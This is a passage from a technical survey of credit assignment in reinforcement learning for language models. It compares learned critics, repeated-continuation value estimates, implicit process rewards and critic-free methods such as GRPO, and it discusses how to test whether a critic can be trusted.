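In the study of 1,460 problems, removing normalization left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. With about 40,300 problems, the improvement was modest. Qi and colleagues suggest that training on the larger set had not yet converged, so the credits were still too large for normalization to do much damage. They recommend leaving normalization out by default, which seems sensible because the argument is sound, even though the measured benefit is small.

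### Choosing segment length and λ

When the student uses tools, the natural segment boundaries are where a result arrives and where the student finishes summarizing it. CARL's results support a λ between 0 and 0.2 for such segments, provided the trainer has warmed up the critic and checked its accuracy. A λ of 0.1 is a reasonable starting point because it did as well as 0 in CARL's tests and can correct some of the critic's errors.

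For long reasoning without tools, the trainer can cut the text into chunks or look for points where the reasoning moves to a new step. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) does the latter and uses the critic's estimates only at those points, to keep errors at individual tokens from accumulating. When choosing segment size, the number of segments is a better guide than their length in tokens. Five segments of 10,000 tokens worked for AC2, but a 3,000-token solution would need much shorter ones. Segments are too short if the typical change in value across one is no larger than the critic's error in measuring it.

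The right λ also depends on where in an attempt the critic is accurate. *SPPO* (2026) shows a token-level critic that could tell good responses from bad ones only near the end of the response. With a low λ, such a critic would give early steps little useful credit, so λ should be higher to let more of the final reward reach them. Under the length-adaptive rule, setting α = −1/ln(w) gives the final reward weight w for the first token. For a weight of 10%, α is about 0.43, close to the value in BPCO.

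A λ that works for segments doesn't carry over to tokens. With three segments and λ = 0.5, the final reward still has a weight of 25% in the first segment's credit. Applying λ = 0.5 per token reduces that weight to below 0.1% for a token ten positions before the last.

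## Testing whether the critic can be trusted

A critic can do well on one test and still give steps the wrong credit, so a trainer needs several tests. Each should use the current student's attempts at tasks held out from the critic's training.

### Error against measured values

The most direct test restarts the student from a prefix many times and compares its success rate with the critic's estimate. If 11 of 16 continuations succeed, the measured value is 0.69, and a critic that estimated 0.60 is off by 0.09. The average gap over many prefixes is the mean absolute error, and the average squared gap is the mean squared error. The measured value is noisy, with a standard error of 0.125 for 16 continuations and 0.031 for 256 when the true value is 0.5.

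A critic can have a low average error and still give no useful credit. Suppose three possible next steps have values of 0.54, 0.50 and 0.46. A critic that rates all three at 0.50 has an average error below 0.03, but it cannot tell the best step from the worst.

The critic's error also depends on which problems are used to test it. Shan and colleagues trained a scalar critic and a generative critic, which reasons in text, on problems from the DeepScaleR collection. They then measured both critics' mean squared error on that collection and on three less familiar sets.

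| Test set | Scalar critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR (familiar) | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 (harder mathematics) | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The generative critic was more accurate on every set, and its percentage lead was larger on the unfamiliar ones. Shan and colleagues conclude that its advantage grows as problems become less familiar. The absolute figures support this less clearly, because the largest reduction was on MATH-500, which the paper classes as only mildly unfamiliar.

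The scalar critic also had a lower error on AIME than on its training problems. The student probably fails most AIME problems, in which case a critic that always predicts a value near zero would look accurate. The lower error is therefore unlikely to mean that the critic evaluates AIME solutions better. To account for this, the trainer can compare the critic's error on each set with the error from always predicting that set's average success rate.

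### Explained variance

Measured against the final rewards R, explained variance is

EV = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R).

A critic that predicts every outcome exactly scores 1, and one that always predicts the same number scores 0.

In the earlier problem, the student chooses approaches A and B equally often, and A succeeds 70% of the time and B 10%. The variance of the reward is 0.24. A critic with exactly the right values after the choice still scores only 0.375, because the remaining variance of 0.15 comes from luck that no critic can predict at that point.

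The highest possible score therefore changes as the student changes. If A came to succeed 95% of the time and B 5%, a perfect critic would score 0.81. In CARL, explained variance rose during training from 0.52 to 0.79 for the 7B model and from 0.48 to 0.76 for the 3B model. Some of that rise may have come from the student becoming more predictable rather than the critic improving.

Kumar and colleagues point out that CARL overtook Search-R1 with PPO at about the time its explained variance reached 0.60, around step 100 for the 7B model and step 150 for the 3B model. But explained variance and CARL's lead both rose steadily, so results from two model sizes are weak evidence that 0.60 is a meaningful threshold.

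Adding 0.2 to every estimate leaves explained variance unchanged, so it can't detect constant errors. A more serious weakness is that a critic can score well on a pool of different problems without distinguishing good steps from bad ones. Suppose the student solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs the student's average success rate on the problem at every step scores 0.81. Because its estimate never changes within an attempt, every step before the last would get zero credit with λ = 0.

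The score is also misleading when the target contains the critic's own predictions. Suppose a critic has learned nothing about success, and its estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 but change by 0.02 from one token to the next. If the target for each token is the critic's estimate at the next token, the explained variance is about 0.995. If the target is the actual outcome and half the attempts succeed, the explained variance is −0.33.

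Qi and colleagues had this problem with bootstrapped targets. A trainer should always calculate explained variance against the final rewards, even if the critic trains on a different target.

### Calibration error and AUC

To measure calibration error, the trainer sorts predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. In CARL's test of its 7B critic, 220 predictions fell between 0.9 and 1.0, and 91.8% of those attempts succeeded. If the average prediction in that bin was 0.95, the gap was about 0.03.

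A critic can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between steps. If 70% of attempts succeed after step A and 10% succeed after step B, with equally many attempts after each, a critic that gives 0.40 after both has zero calibration error, because 40% of all the attempts succeed. But it underrates A by 0.30 and overrates B by 0.30. CARL's published calibration figures cover only estimates made before the student has written anything, so they don't test the critic's judgment of steps.

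AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two successes have predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failures have 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four success-failure pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A critic that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average.

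AUC doesn't depend on the scale of the estimates. Dividing all of a critic's predictions by ten would leave its AUC unchanged but shrink the credit for intermediate steps to a tenth. As with explained variance, a critic can also score well by separating easy problems from hard ones.

Kumar and colleagues used AUC to test whether the critic could separate questions within the student's knowledge from those beyond it. The AUC was 0.93 at 7B and 0.85 at 3B. The 7B critic warmed up on random data reached 0.72, so it had learned something about which questions were harder. But its Brier score, the average squared error against actual outcomes, was 0.266, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 0.5.

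### Ranking alternative next steps

To test ranking at a single point, the trainer samples several next steps from the same prefix and measures the value of each with many continuations. Top-1 accuracy is how often the critic gives its highest estimate to the step with the highest measured value. If the measured values are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, a critic that estimates 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 ranks the best step first, while one that estimates 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 does not, although its estimates are closer on average.

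Because all the candidates share a prefix, a critic can't improve its score by recognizing that the problem is easy. But many steps hardly change the chance of success. If the candidates have nearly equal values, noise determines which one measures highest, and even a perfect critic would often be marked wrong. Top-1 accuracy also counts a harmless mistake between values of 0.51 and 0.50 the same as a serious one between 0.90 and 0.10.

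### VinePPO's analysis of PPO critics

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) used a ranking test to examine the critics that PPO trains for mathematical reasoning, and researchers often cite the result as evidence against critics. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that poor critics could explain why methods without critics, such as GRPO, were already getting strong results. Wen and colleagues cite this work for the common view that critics are too inaccurate to use without final rewards.

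The main analysis used DeepSeekMath 7B, a language model for mathematics, on the MATH benchmark. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the value at each reasoning step with 256 continuations and counted the critic's estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy was low at first and gradually rose to 65%. The critic often rated states as promising when the language model had almost no chance of success, and it often made the opposite mistake.

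They also sampled five possible next steps from the same state. For most of training, the critic identified the best one at close to the chance rate of 20%, and it improved only slightly.

For comparison, the researchers tested their own method, which replaces the critic's estimate with the average result of a few extra continuations. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value 70% to 90% of the time and identified the best next step much more reliably than the critic did. The method uses nine continuations by default, so its estimates are multiples of 1/9. If the true value is 0.5, the closest estimates are 0.444 and 0.556, both outside the 0.05 limit. An accuracy of 70% to 90% therefore suggests that most of the tested states had values near 0 or 1. Even at its best, the PPO critic was off by more than 0.05 in about a third of these mostly clear-cut cases.

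Insufficient training does not seem to explain the failure. Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO extensively and took its critics' explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9 as a sign that they were well trained. But as the example with easy and hard problems shows, a critic can reach an explained variance of 0.81 without distinguishing between steps.

### What later tests changed

Later work found the same weakness in ordinary PPO critics on other tasks. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested critics for agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based world or shop on a simulated website. They sampled several actions from the same point in a task, continued the task to the end several times after each action, and checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions correctly. For actions far from the end of the task, its accuracy was close to chance.

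The two analyses found critics weakest at different stages of an attempt. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the average error grew as the reasoning went on. They suspect that the critic had memorized early steps, which resemble its training data, and could not generalize to the more varied later ones. Liu and colleagues found the worst performance early in the task. The two groups used different tasks and measures, so it isn't safe to assume that either pattern holds in general. A trainer can check where a particular critic is weakest by plotting its accuracy against position in the attempt.

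Shan and colleagues obtained better rankings from critics that they had first trained on a frozen student. The table shows top-1 accuracy.

| Candidate steps | Chance | Scalar critic | Generative critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

Both critics did better than chance with every number of candidates. The scalar critic's accuracy rose relative to chance as candidates were added, from 1.2 times the chance rate with two to 1.6 times with eight, although Shan and colleagues write that it falls quickly toward chance. The generative critic is clearly better, but it still misses the best of eight steps two times in three. Some of those misses may come from candidates with nearly equal values.

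CARL makes the critic's job easier by requiring fewer estimates. Kumar and colleagues note that their critic scores three to seven points in a typical attempt, while a token-level critic scores hundreds. Together, these studies suggest that pretraining, written reasoning and well-chosen scoring points can produce a better critic, but not that Kazemnejad and colleagues were wrong about the critics they tested.

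### The sign of value changes

When λ = 0, a trainer can test credit assignment directly by finding steps that clearly helped or hurt and checking whether the critic's estimate moved in the right direction. In the earlier search for a director's birth year, the estimate fell from 0.68 to 0.46 when the summary left out the year, so the step correctly received negative credit.

Kumar and colleagues took 300 examples of a search followed by a summary, at most one from each attempt. An annotator checked whether the search results contained the fact needed for the answer and whether the summary kept it.

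| What happened | Examples | Expected change | Correct sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The summary kept the fact | 175 | Rise | 139 (79.4%) |
| The summary lost the fact | 86 | Fall | 62 (72.1%) |

In the other 39 examples, the search had not found the fact. The 95% margins of error are roughly 6 and 9 percentage points, so both results are well above chance.

A trainer has to test the critic on good and bad steps together, because a critic whose estimate rose after every summary would score 100% on the good steps and 0% on the bad ones. The test also treats a fall of 0.01 the same as a fall of 0.40, so it can fail to detect credit that has the right sign but the wrong size.

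The labels are also an imperfect guide to value. If the student can produce the omitted fact without the summary, its chance of success may not fall, so some of the critic's 24 apparent errors in the second group could be correct. Running continuations from before and after each summary would show whether the chance of success fell. The test needs a few hundred human labels, but only to check the critic, not to train it.

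### AC2's readiness test

A trainer can also limit how much the student's training depends on the critic. AC2, which scores unfinished attempts, does this separately for each problem. Until AC2 trusts the critic on a problem, all 16 continuations from a prefix run to the end, and the critic's error is the gap between its estimate at the prefix and their average reward. AC2 starts to rely on the critic for a problem when three conditions hold:

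- The average error over all prefixes in the last five training steps is below a general threshold.
- The error the last time this problem came up is below a stricter threshold.
- The student has solved the problem at least once.

The last condition matters because a critic that always predicts zero has no error on a problem the student never solves, even though its estimates would give the student nothing to learn from.

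AC2 still runs full continuations on a quarter of trusted problems to check whether the critic's error is growing. The average error first fell below the general threshold after 7 training steps, and about 70% of sampled problems were ready by step 200.

Wen and colleagues removed the check on individual problems, so that AC2 relied on the critic for every problem once the average error was low enough. The student's score fell from 13.56% at step 30 to 13.10% at step 40. A version with the check had reached 15.33% by step 40, when only 18% of sampled problems had passed it. Neither version used audits or groups of short continuations. The gap is substantial, but it comes from a short stretch of training.

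The readiness test can pass problems on which the critic is inaccurate. A problem's latest error may come from a single prefix, where the critic's estimate can be accurate by luck. At step 80, Wen and colleagues ran new continuations for 256 problems that had passed, and the critic's average error at the prefix was 0.211.

### Mixing the critic with a group average

TETHER, which Venkatraman and colleagues introduce in *Le Critique*, combines the critic's estimate V with G, the average reward of the student's other attempts at the same problem. The baseline is

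b = (1 − ρ)G + ρV.

If G is 0.50, V is 0.80 and ρ is 0.3, the baseline is 0.59, and a successful attempt earns a credit of 0.41. Training starts with ρ = 0, so the critic has no influence at first. After each batch, the trainer finds the ρ that would have predicted the rewards best,

ρ = Σ(R − G)(V − G) / Σ(V − G)²,

and moves the running value of ρ slightly toward it. The new value applies only to the next batch, so that no attempt's baseline depends on its own reward.

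TETHER did better than the critic alone on all four tasks that Venkatraman and colleagues tried. It beat the group average on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, matched it on predicting what programs do, and did worse on Sudoku.

The Sudoku result shows why a trainer should test the critic early. By the end of training, ρ was higher for Sudoku than for any other task, so the critic had become useful there. Yet training with the critic alone had done worst on Sudoku. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the critic's poor early estimates slowed the student, and that its later accuracy did not make up for this.

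TETHER uses the same ρ for every token, although a critic may be accurate only late in an attempt. Venkatraman and colleagues propose fitting a separate ρ for each part of the attempt. TETHER also requires several attempts at each problem.

### Weighting credit by the critic's reliability

SCALE, the method in *From Outcomes to Steps*, adds a second output to the critic that predicts whether the agent will complete the task. Changes in this prediction provide extra credit for each action, on top of the usual PPO credit. SCALE multiplies the extra credit by a reliability weight,

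c = [1 − Brier / (p(1 − p))] × EV,

where p is the success rate in the batch and p(1 − p) is the Brier score of a critic that always predicts p. Each factor is limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a success rate of 0.5, a Brier score of 0.15 and an explained variance of 0.45, the weight is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18.

The two measures overlap heavily, although Liu and colleagues describe them as complementary. The Brier score equals the variance of the prediction errors plus the square of their average. When predictions are right on average, the two factors are therefore equal, and the weight is the square of the explained variance. The weight also cannot detect the problem that Liu and colleagues found in PPO critics, because a critic that separates easy tasks from hard ones but cannot rank actions could still get a high weight.

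The weighting still helped. These scores are averages over four attempts per task by an 8-billion-parameter student model on BFCL-v4, which tests how well models call software functions, and AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| Explained variance as the only weight | 50.00 | 47.81 |
| Brier score as the only weight | 49.25 | 47.04 |
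| Extra credit without weighting | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| No extra credit | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| Extra credit from one step only | 39.75 | 31.14 |

The last row, which is equivalent to setting λ = 0 for the extra credit, did much worse than using no extra credit. In CARL, λ = 0 was among the best settings. This may be because SCALE's critic judges small changes between neighbouring actions less accurately, so its reliability weight can't replace testing the credit itself.

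Explained Variance Policy Optimization (EVPO) is another 2026 method that adapts how much training uses the critic. Wen and colleagues report that EVPO sets this amount separately for each problem, as AC2 does, but still needs finished attempts at every problem. Explained variance (EV) suits such decisions when λ = 1, because the credit is then R − V and its variance divided by the variance of the reward is 1 − EV. When EV is below zero, the critic makes the credit noisier than a constant baseline would.

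### Do errors matter if the student still improves?

AC2's student improved although the critic's average error at the prefix was 0.211. On ready problems, the student's credit comes from comparing the critic's value at the end of each of 16 continuations with the average of all 16. It doesn't use the critic's estimate at the prefix, and an error shared by all 16 endings, such as overrating each by 0.2, cancels out.

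Wen and colleagues also compared the average of the 16 end values with the average final reward, and the error was only 0.065. This figure makes the critic look more accurate than it is, because a continuation that finished within the 10,000-token limit contributes its actual reward to both averages. In 91 of the 256 groups, every continuation had finished, so the error was zero. In the other 165, it averaged about 0.10.

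In those 165 groups, the correlation between the critic-based credits and credits from the final rewards was 0.388. Even an exact critic's correlation would be well below 1, because the final reward also depends on luck after the scored text ends. It would equal the square root of the share of the reward's variance that the scored text accounts for. If that share were a fifth, the correlation would be √(1/5), or 0.45. The observed correlation is not far below this, although continuations that had already finished inflate it.

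Wen and colleagues argue that credits from final rewards should not be treated as ground truth, since AC2 outperformed a version of GRPO that used them. A single final reward is indeed a noisy standard, but AC2's better results don't prove that its credits are more accurate, because it also saves computation by writing shorter continuations. A better test would be to run several continuations from each end point and compare their average reward with the critic's estimate.

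A student's improvement is weak evidence that its critic is good. Without warm-up, CARL's 7B critic could barely separate questions the student could answer from those it could not, with an AUC of 0.54. The student still reached 39.2% on HotpotQA, compared with about 31% for the untrained model with the same tools. It could improve without an accurate critic at the start because the final segment's credit includes the real reward and the critic kept learning during training. The critic's early errors still mattered, since the student did much better with the curated warm-up.

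How much the critic's errors matter depends on λ. At λ = 1, they only add noise, and explained variance against final rewards measures how much noise the critic removes. In the main experiments of *Le Critique*, which used λ = 1, giving the critic extra information helped the student most on Sudoku, where it also raised explained variance most.

When λ is near 0, a critic error that favours one step over another changes what the student learns. Random errors partly cancel over many attempts. For example, if all changes in value were the same size, a critic that got the sign right 79.4% of the time would still push the student in the right direction on average, at about 59% of full strength. But errors that recur whenever the student takes a certain kind of step do not cancel, so before lowering λ, a trainer should check the critic's rankings and signs separately for each kind of step, such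 as searches, summaries and calculations.

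## Critics compared with extra rollouts and with no critic at all

A critic is one of several ways to use a checker that scores only final answers. The trainer can also run the student several times from each step and count the correct answers, take token scores from a model trained to tell correct attempts from wrong ones, or give every token in an attempt the same credit. None of these methods needs step labels, so the choice depends on how much compute each one uses and how well it assigns credit.

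### Step labels from repeated continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced the method that later work on automatic step labels followed. They cut a solution after each step, had a model write eight endings from that point, and checked the final answers. A step's soft label is the share of endings that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if any ending does and 0 otherwise. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained a process reward model on the hard labels.

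A student trained with that reward model, which scored each step, improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on the MATH benchmark. With a reward model that scored only whole solutions, it reached 31.3%. On GSM8K, the student improved from 77.9% to 84.1% with step scores and to 81.8% with whole-solution scores.

Hard labels overrate weak positions because they count a step as correct if any sampled ending succeeds. If 10% of endings from a step succeed, at least one of eight will be correct 57% of the time. In 2024 Alex Havrilla and colleagues used a similar target for their stepwise outcome reward models, which predict whether the current student would reach the right answer if it tried many times from a given step. Credit for a step depends on how often the student succeeds from there, but this target is closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all.

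Math-Shepherd's labels also estimate the completer's chance of reaching the correct answer rather than the student's, and they stay fixed as the student learns. Before reinforcement learning, using the reward model to choose among 256 solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on a 500-problem sample of MATH, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, the reward model gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger student. A critic trained alongside the student is less prone to this problem.

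### What 80 continuations cost

Take a solution of 1,000 tokens in ten equal steps. To credit every step, the trainer needs the value at the start and after each of the first nine steps, since the tenth ends in a known reward. Eight continuations from each of those ten points make 80. If each continuation is as long as the part of the solution it replaces, the student has to write

8 × (1,000 + 900 + … + 100) = 44,000 tokens.

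For a solution of L tokens in N steps, sampling K continuations per point takes K · L · (N + 1)/2 tokens in total. If steps stay the same length, a solution twice as long needs almost four times as many tokens.

A critic processes the original 1,000 tokens in one pass, and training it on them takes roughly three more passes' worth of computation. If the critic is as large as the student, the total computation is equivalent to processing 4,000 tokens, about an eleventh of what the extra rollouts require. The difference in time can be even larger, because the student generates each continuation one token at a time, while the critic processes all the tokens at once.

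Extra rollouts give estimates with no systematic error, but the estimates are noisy. At a true success rate of 0.5, the average of eight rollouts has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.25. Many steps change the success rate by much less than 0.25.

### VinePPO

VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, skips the reward model and uses the averages directly. It estimates the value of state s from K fresh continuations with rewards R₁ to R_K,

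V̂(s) = (R₁ + … + R_K)/K,

and gives every token in a step the credit V̂(after) − V̂(before). The continuations come from the current student, so the estimates cannot go stale. They serve only to measure value, and the student does not train on them.

The main experiments compared VinePPO with PPO on MATH and GSM8K, using 64 training attempts per question for each method. That count leaves out VinePPO's continuations, so elapsed time on the same hardware is a fairer measure. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's with a 1.1-billion-parameter student and up to twice as long with a 7-billion-parameter student. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller student and two thirds of the time with the larger. Raising K, the number of continuations per step, from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy and shortened the time needed to reach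 a given score. VinePPO also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that the 7B critic and its optimizer occupied.

PPO and VinePPO differ in λ as well as in how they estimate value, although Kazemnejad and colleagues write that value estimation is the only difference. Their tuned PPO used λ = 1, while VinePPO's credit corresponds to λ = 0, so part of VinePPO's advantage may come from crediting steps separately. Their search over λ went no lower than 0.95, though the PPO critics ranked steps so poorly that a low λ would probably have done worse. The result is good evidence against those critics, but weaker evidence against a critic that has passed tests of ranking and sign. The responses were also at most 1,024 tokens long, which limited the compute needed for the continuations.

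### Fewer points, and continuations that also train the student

For short solutions, *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation by estimating value only at the ends of segments, rather than at every step. A segment ends after every five tokens to which the student gave a low probability, because the attempt could have gone differently at those tokens. This fits the VinePPO experiments, in which most steps barely changed the chance of success.

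With nine continuations per boundary and a 1.1-billion-parameter student, the method scored 56.7% on GSM8K, compared with 45.7% for GRPO. It also generated its data in less time than VinePPO. Segments with two uncertain tokens did slightly better than segments with five, and segments with 100 did much worse.

However, much of the lead over GRPO comes from a simpler part of Guo and colleagues' method, a filter that applies credit only to low-probability tokens. Adding this filter to GRPO, without any step credit, raised its score from 45.7% to 53.6%. Guo and colleagues' method scored 55.0% without the filter. Segment credit therefore added 9.3 points when neither method had the filter and 3.1 points when both did.

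For long solutions, one method arranges the attempts as a tree. The model being trained writes six openings to a problem, continues each in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete attempts. The value of a segment is the average result of all the attempts that pass through it, and its credit is that value minus the average for the segments that share its parent. An opening's value is therefore an average of 36 results, and a middle segment's is an average of six. The model trains on every branch whose credit is not zero, so the continuations used to estimate value also serve as training data instead of being discarded.

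The table shows accuracy on the 500-problem sample of MATH for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training limited both methods to 4,000 tokens.

| Limit on length in the test | Before training | GRPO | Tree method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The tree method's large lead almost disappears when the student model has enough tokens to finish its answers. The method seems mainly to have trained the student to reach answers in fewer tokens, as Guo and colleagues also suspect. That is useful, but it is different from learning to solve problems the student couldn't solve before.

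Guo and colleagues avoid a critic because each problem resembles a separate environment, and a handful of attempts at it gives a critic little to learn from. This describes the difficulty fairly, but a trainer can test whether a critic can apply what it learned from other problems. Guo and colleagues did not compare the tree method with a pretrained critic on long solutions, so it is still unclear which would do better on them with the same computation.

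### When the trainer cannot go back

Extra rollouts require a way to return to an earlier state. For a written solution, the trainer feeds the text back to the student. But if an agent has sent a message, changed a file or placed an order, feeding back the transcript doesn't undo it. Zhang separates three things that researchers often treat as one: re-reading the text, resuming the exact internal state of the model, and restoring the outside environment. Even re-reading can add some noise, so Zhang recommends repeating branches that should be identical to measure that noise.

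A critic works from the record of a single attempt, so it can score tasks that the trainer cannot replay. This is probably its clearest advantage over extra rollouts. However, it cannot account for information missing from the record. If a command works only when a server is up and the transcript doesn't show whether it is, the critic can at best average over both cases. Zhang constructs an example in which the same text, actions and rewards are consistent with both a helpful action and a harmful one.

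### Token scores from a log-probability ratio

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024; not the VC-PPO team) score each token without running any continuations. Their main argument for the method is that it saves computation. By their count, labelling steps with Math-Shepherd's method and training on the labels takes 38.8 times as much computation as training on outcomes.

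They start with two copies of a language model. One, π_ref, stays frozen. The other, π_φ, learns from whole attempts marked right or wrong. The score of an attempt y is

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β sets the scale. Training raises this score for correct attempts and lowers it for wrong ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum with one term per token:

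r(y) = Σ β log [π_φ(yᵢ | earlier tokens) / π_ref(yᵢ | earlier tokens)].

Each term is the reward for its token, and a step's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Researchers call this an implicit process reward because it is a by-product of training a model on whole attempts.

Let q be the sum of the terms up to some point in the attempt. Yuan and colleagues prove that

q = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)],

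where the average runs over the ways π_ref might finish the attempt. The proof is short. The quantity exp(r(y)/β) is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole text, and it splits into a ratio for the part already written and a ratio for the ending. Averaged over endings from π_ref, the second ratio becomes the sum of π_φ's probabilities for all possible endings, which is 1. Only the ratio for the written part remains, and β times its logarithm is q.

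### What the ratio estimates

Yuan and colleagues describe q as an exact expectation of the outcome reward, but q differs from the value a critic estimates. It averages the trained model's own score, not the checker's result. The proof assumes nothing about training, so the identity would hold even for a model that had learned nothing. The average is also taken over endings written by the frozen reference model, whereas a critic estimates the current student's success rate.

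The kind of average matters too. An exponential average gives extra weight to the best endings, so it lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. Yuan and colleagues use β = 0.05, which puts it close to the maximum. In the earlier problem, approach A succeeds 70% of the time, approach B 10%, and the student as a whole 40%. Suppose the reference model has the same success rates and the trained score is exactly 1 higher for correct attempts than for wrong ones. Choosing A then scores about 0.05 × ln(0.70/0.40) = +0.028, and choosing B scores about 0.05 × ln(0.10/0.40) = −0.069. The signs are right, but the penalty is two and a half times the reward, even though the true changes in value are equal in size, at 0.30.

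Yuan and colleagues argue that q should be more accurate than Math-Shepherd's labels because it falls between the soft label, which they consider too low, and the hard label, which is too high. But if the student writes the continuations, the soft label already has the right target for crediting that student, because a low success rate on a hard problem correctly describes the student.

In practice, fitting the total scores also does not guarantee that they are divided correctly among the tokens. If π_φ had the right total for every possible attempt, the correct token scores would follow. In the experiments, it was trained on eight attempts at each of 33,000 problems. Training adjusts the totals for those attempts, and how each total is divided among the tokens depends on how the model generalizes.

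### Do implicit rewards find faulty steps?

Yuan and colleagues originally tested the scores by using them to choose the best of up to 64 solutions. Their models beat their own version of Math-Shepherd, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training brought no further improvement. But choosing between solutions is easier than finding the errors in them, because a model can pick the right solution without knowing where the others went wrong.

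ProcessBench tests that directly. A model has to identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on error-free ones, so that a model that accepts everything gets 0. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), the implicit reward model averaged 23.8 out of 100 when judged on the running total and 25.4 when judged on each step's own score. A modified version from the same paper did better on both. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested several kinds of reward model on ProcessBench, and the best overall had trained on large-scale step supervision.

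A model with a low F1 can still assign useful credit, because some wrong steps are harmless to the student. But many first errors ruin the answer, and a score near 25 means the model misplaces or misses most errors, or raises many false alarms. The ratio is therefore an unreliable way to locate mistakes.

PRIME, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the student with implicit rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME updates π_φ on each new batch of attempts and their results, so the scores can stay current as the student changes. It then adds the token scores to the outcome reward and compares each attempt with the others at the same problem.

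This removes the need for step labels but gives up much of what a trainer gains by dropping the critic, since π_φ is a second language model to store and train and π_ref may be a third. PRIME also still needs several attempts per problem. Its token scores add up to r(y), a learned score, whereas a critic's changes in value add up to the real reward minus the starting value. If π_φ overrates a certain style of solution, PRIME rewards the student for that style until an update corrects the score.

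### The case for no step credit

GRPO and its relatives avoid these problems by giving every token in an attempt the same credit. They do not need a critic, so they do not require warm-up, calibration tests or a choice of λ. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as widely used for training reasoning models.

Giving every step in an attempt the same credit is also less crude than a single failed attempt suggests, because over many attempts the model still learns which approach works better. Zhang calls this method a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts but becomes less informative over many turns.

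In Shan and colleagues' experiments, a pretrained scalar critic gave results only 0.17 points better than GRPO, which uses no critic. However, Guo and colleagues found that GRPO overfit quickly on GSM8K. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, while accuracy on held-out problems levelled off early and the student's answers became less varied.

### Does critic-free training already carry a value signal?

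*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods without a critic work so well. It starts with an idealized model whose every action is a smooth function of its state plus random noise. Training this model involves working backwards from the reward to find how a small change in each earlier state would have changed the reward. On average, that quantity equals the slope of the value function at that state. The update in this idealized case therefore contains information about value even though no critic predicts it.

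A real student samples discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through that random choice. Asadulaev and colleagues point out that gradients still reach earlier hidden states through attention, because later tokens draw on those states. They bound the missing part of the gradient by a constant times √(H/log M), where H is the student's uncertainty about the next token and M is the size of its vocabulary, so little is missing when the student is nearly certain.

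The argument does not show that GRPO distinguishes good steps from bad ones. GRPO gives every later token the same credit, so the signal that reaches an early state through attention reflects that state's influence on the later text, multiplied by the result of the whole attempt. In the failed attempt at the tangent problem, the sound opening and the mistake would both still get −0.65. The bound is also weakest at the tokens where the student is uncertain, which Guo and colleagues identify as the likely turning points.

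The experiments cannot settle the matter either, because the answer in their task is a single token, which leaves no sequence of steps among which to divide credit. Asadulaev and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model at 20 stages of its pretraining and trained it to copy one of four labels, A to D, with the probability of the right label as the reward. The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the improvement from training. The researchers describe the setup as partly toy-like.

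### One attempt per problem against sixteen

Qi and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a critic with a group average. They compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Every method got the same number of attempts per iteration and the same rule for limiting updates. BPCO made only one attempt at each problem, so it covered 16 times as many problems.

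With a 1.5-billion-parameter student and about 40,300 problems, BPCO did better than the group method in both training reward and accuracy on AIME 2025. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, BPCO did better on the version that had already had further training and about as well on the base version. On open-ended prompts graded against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but the group method eventually caught up.

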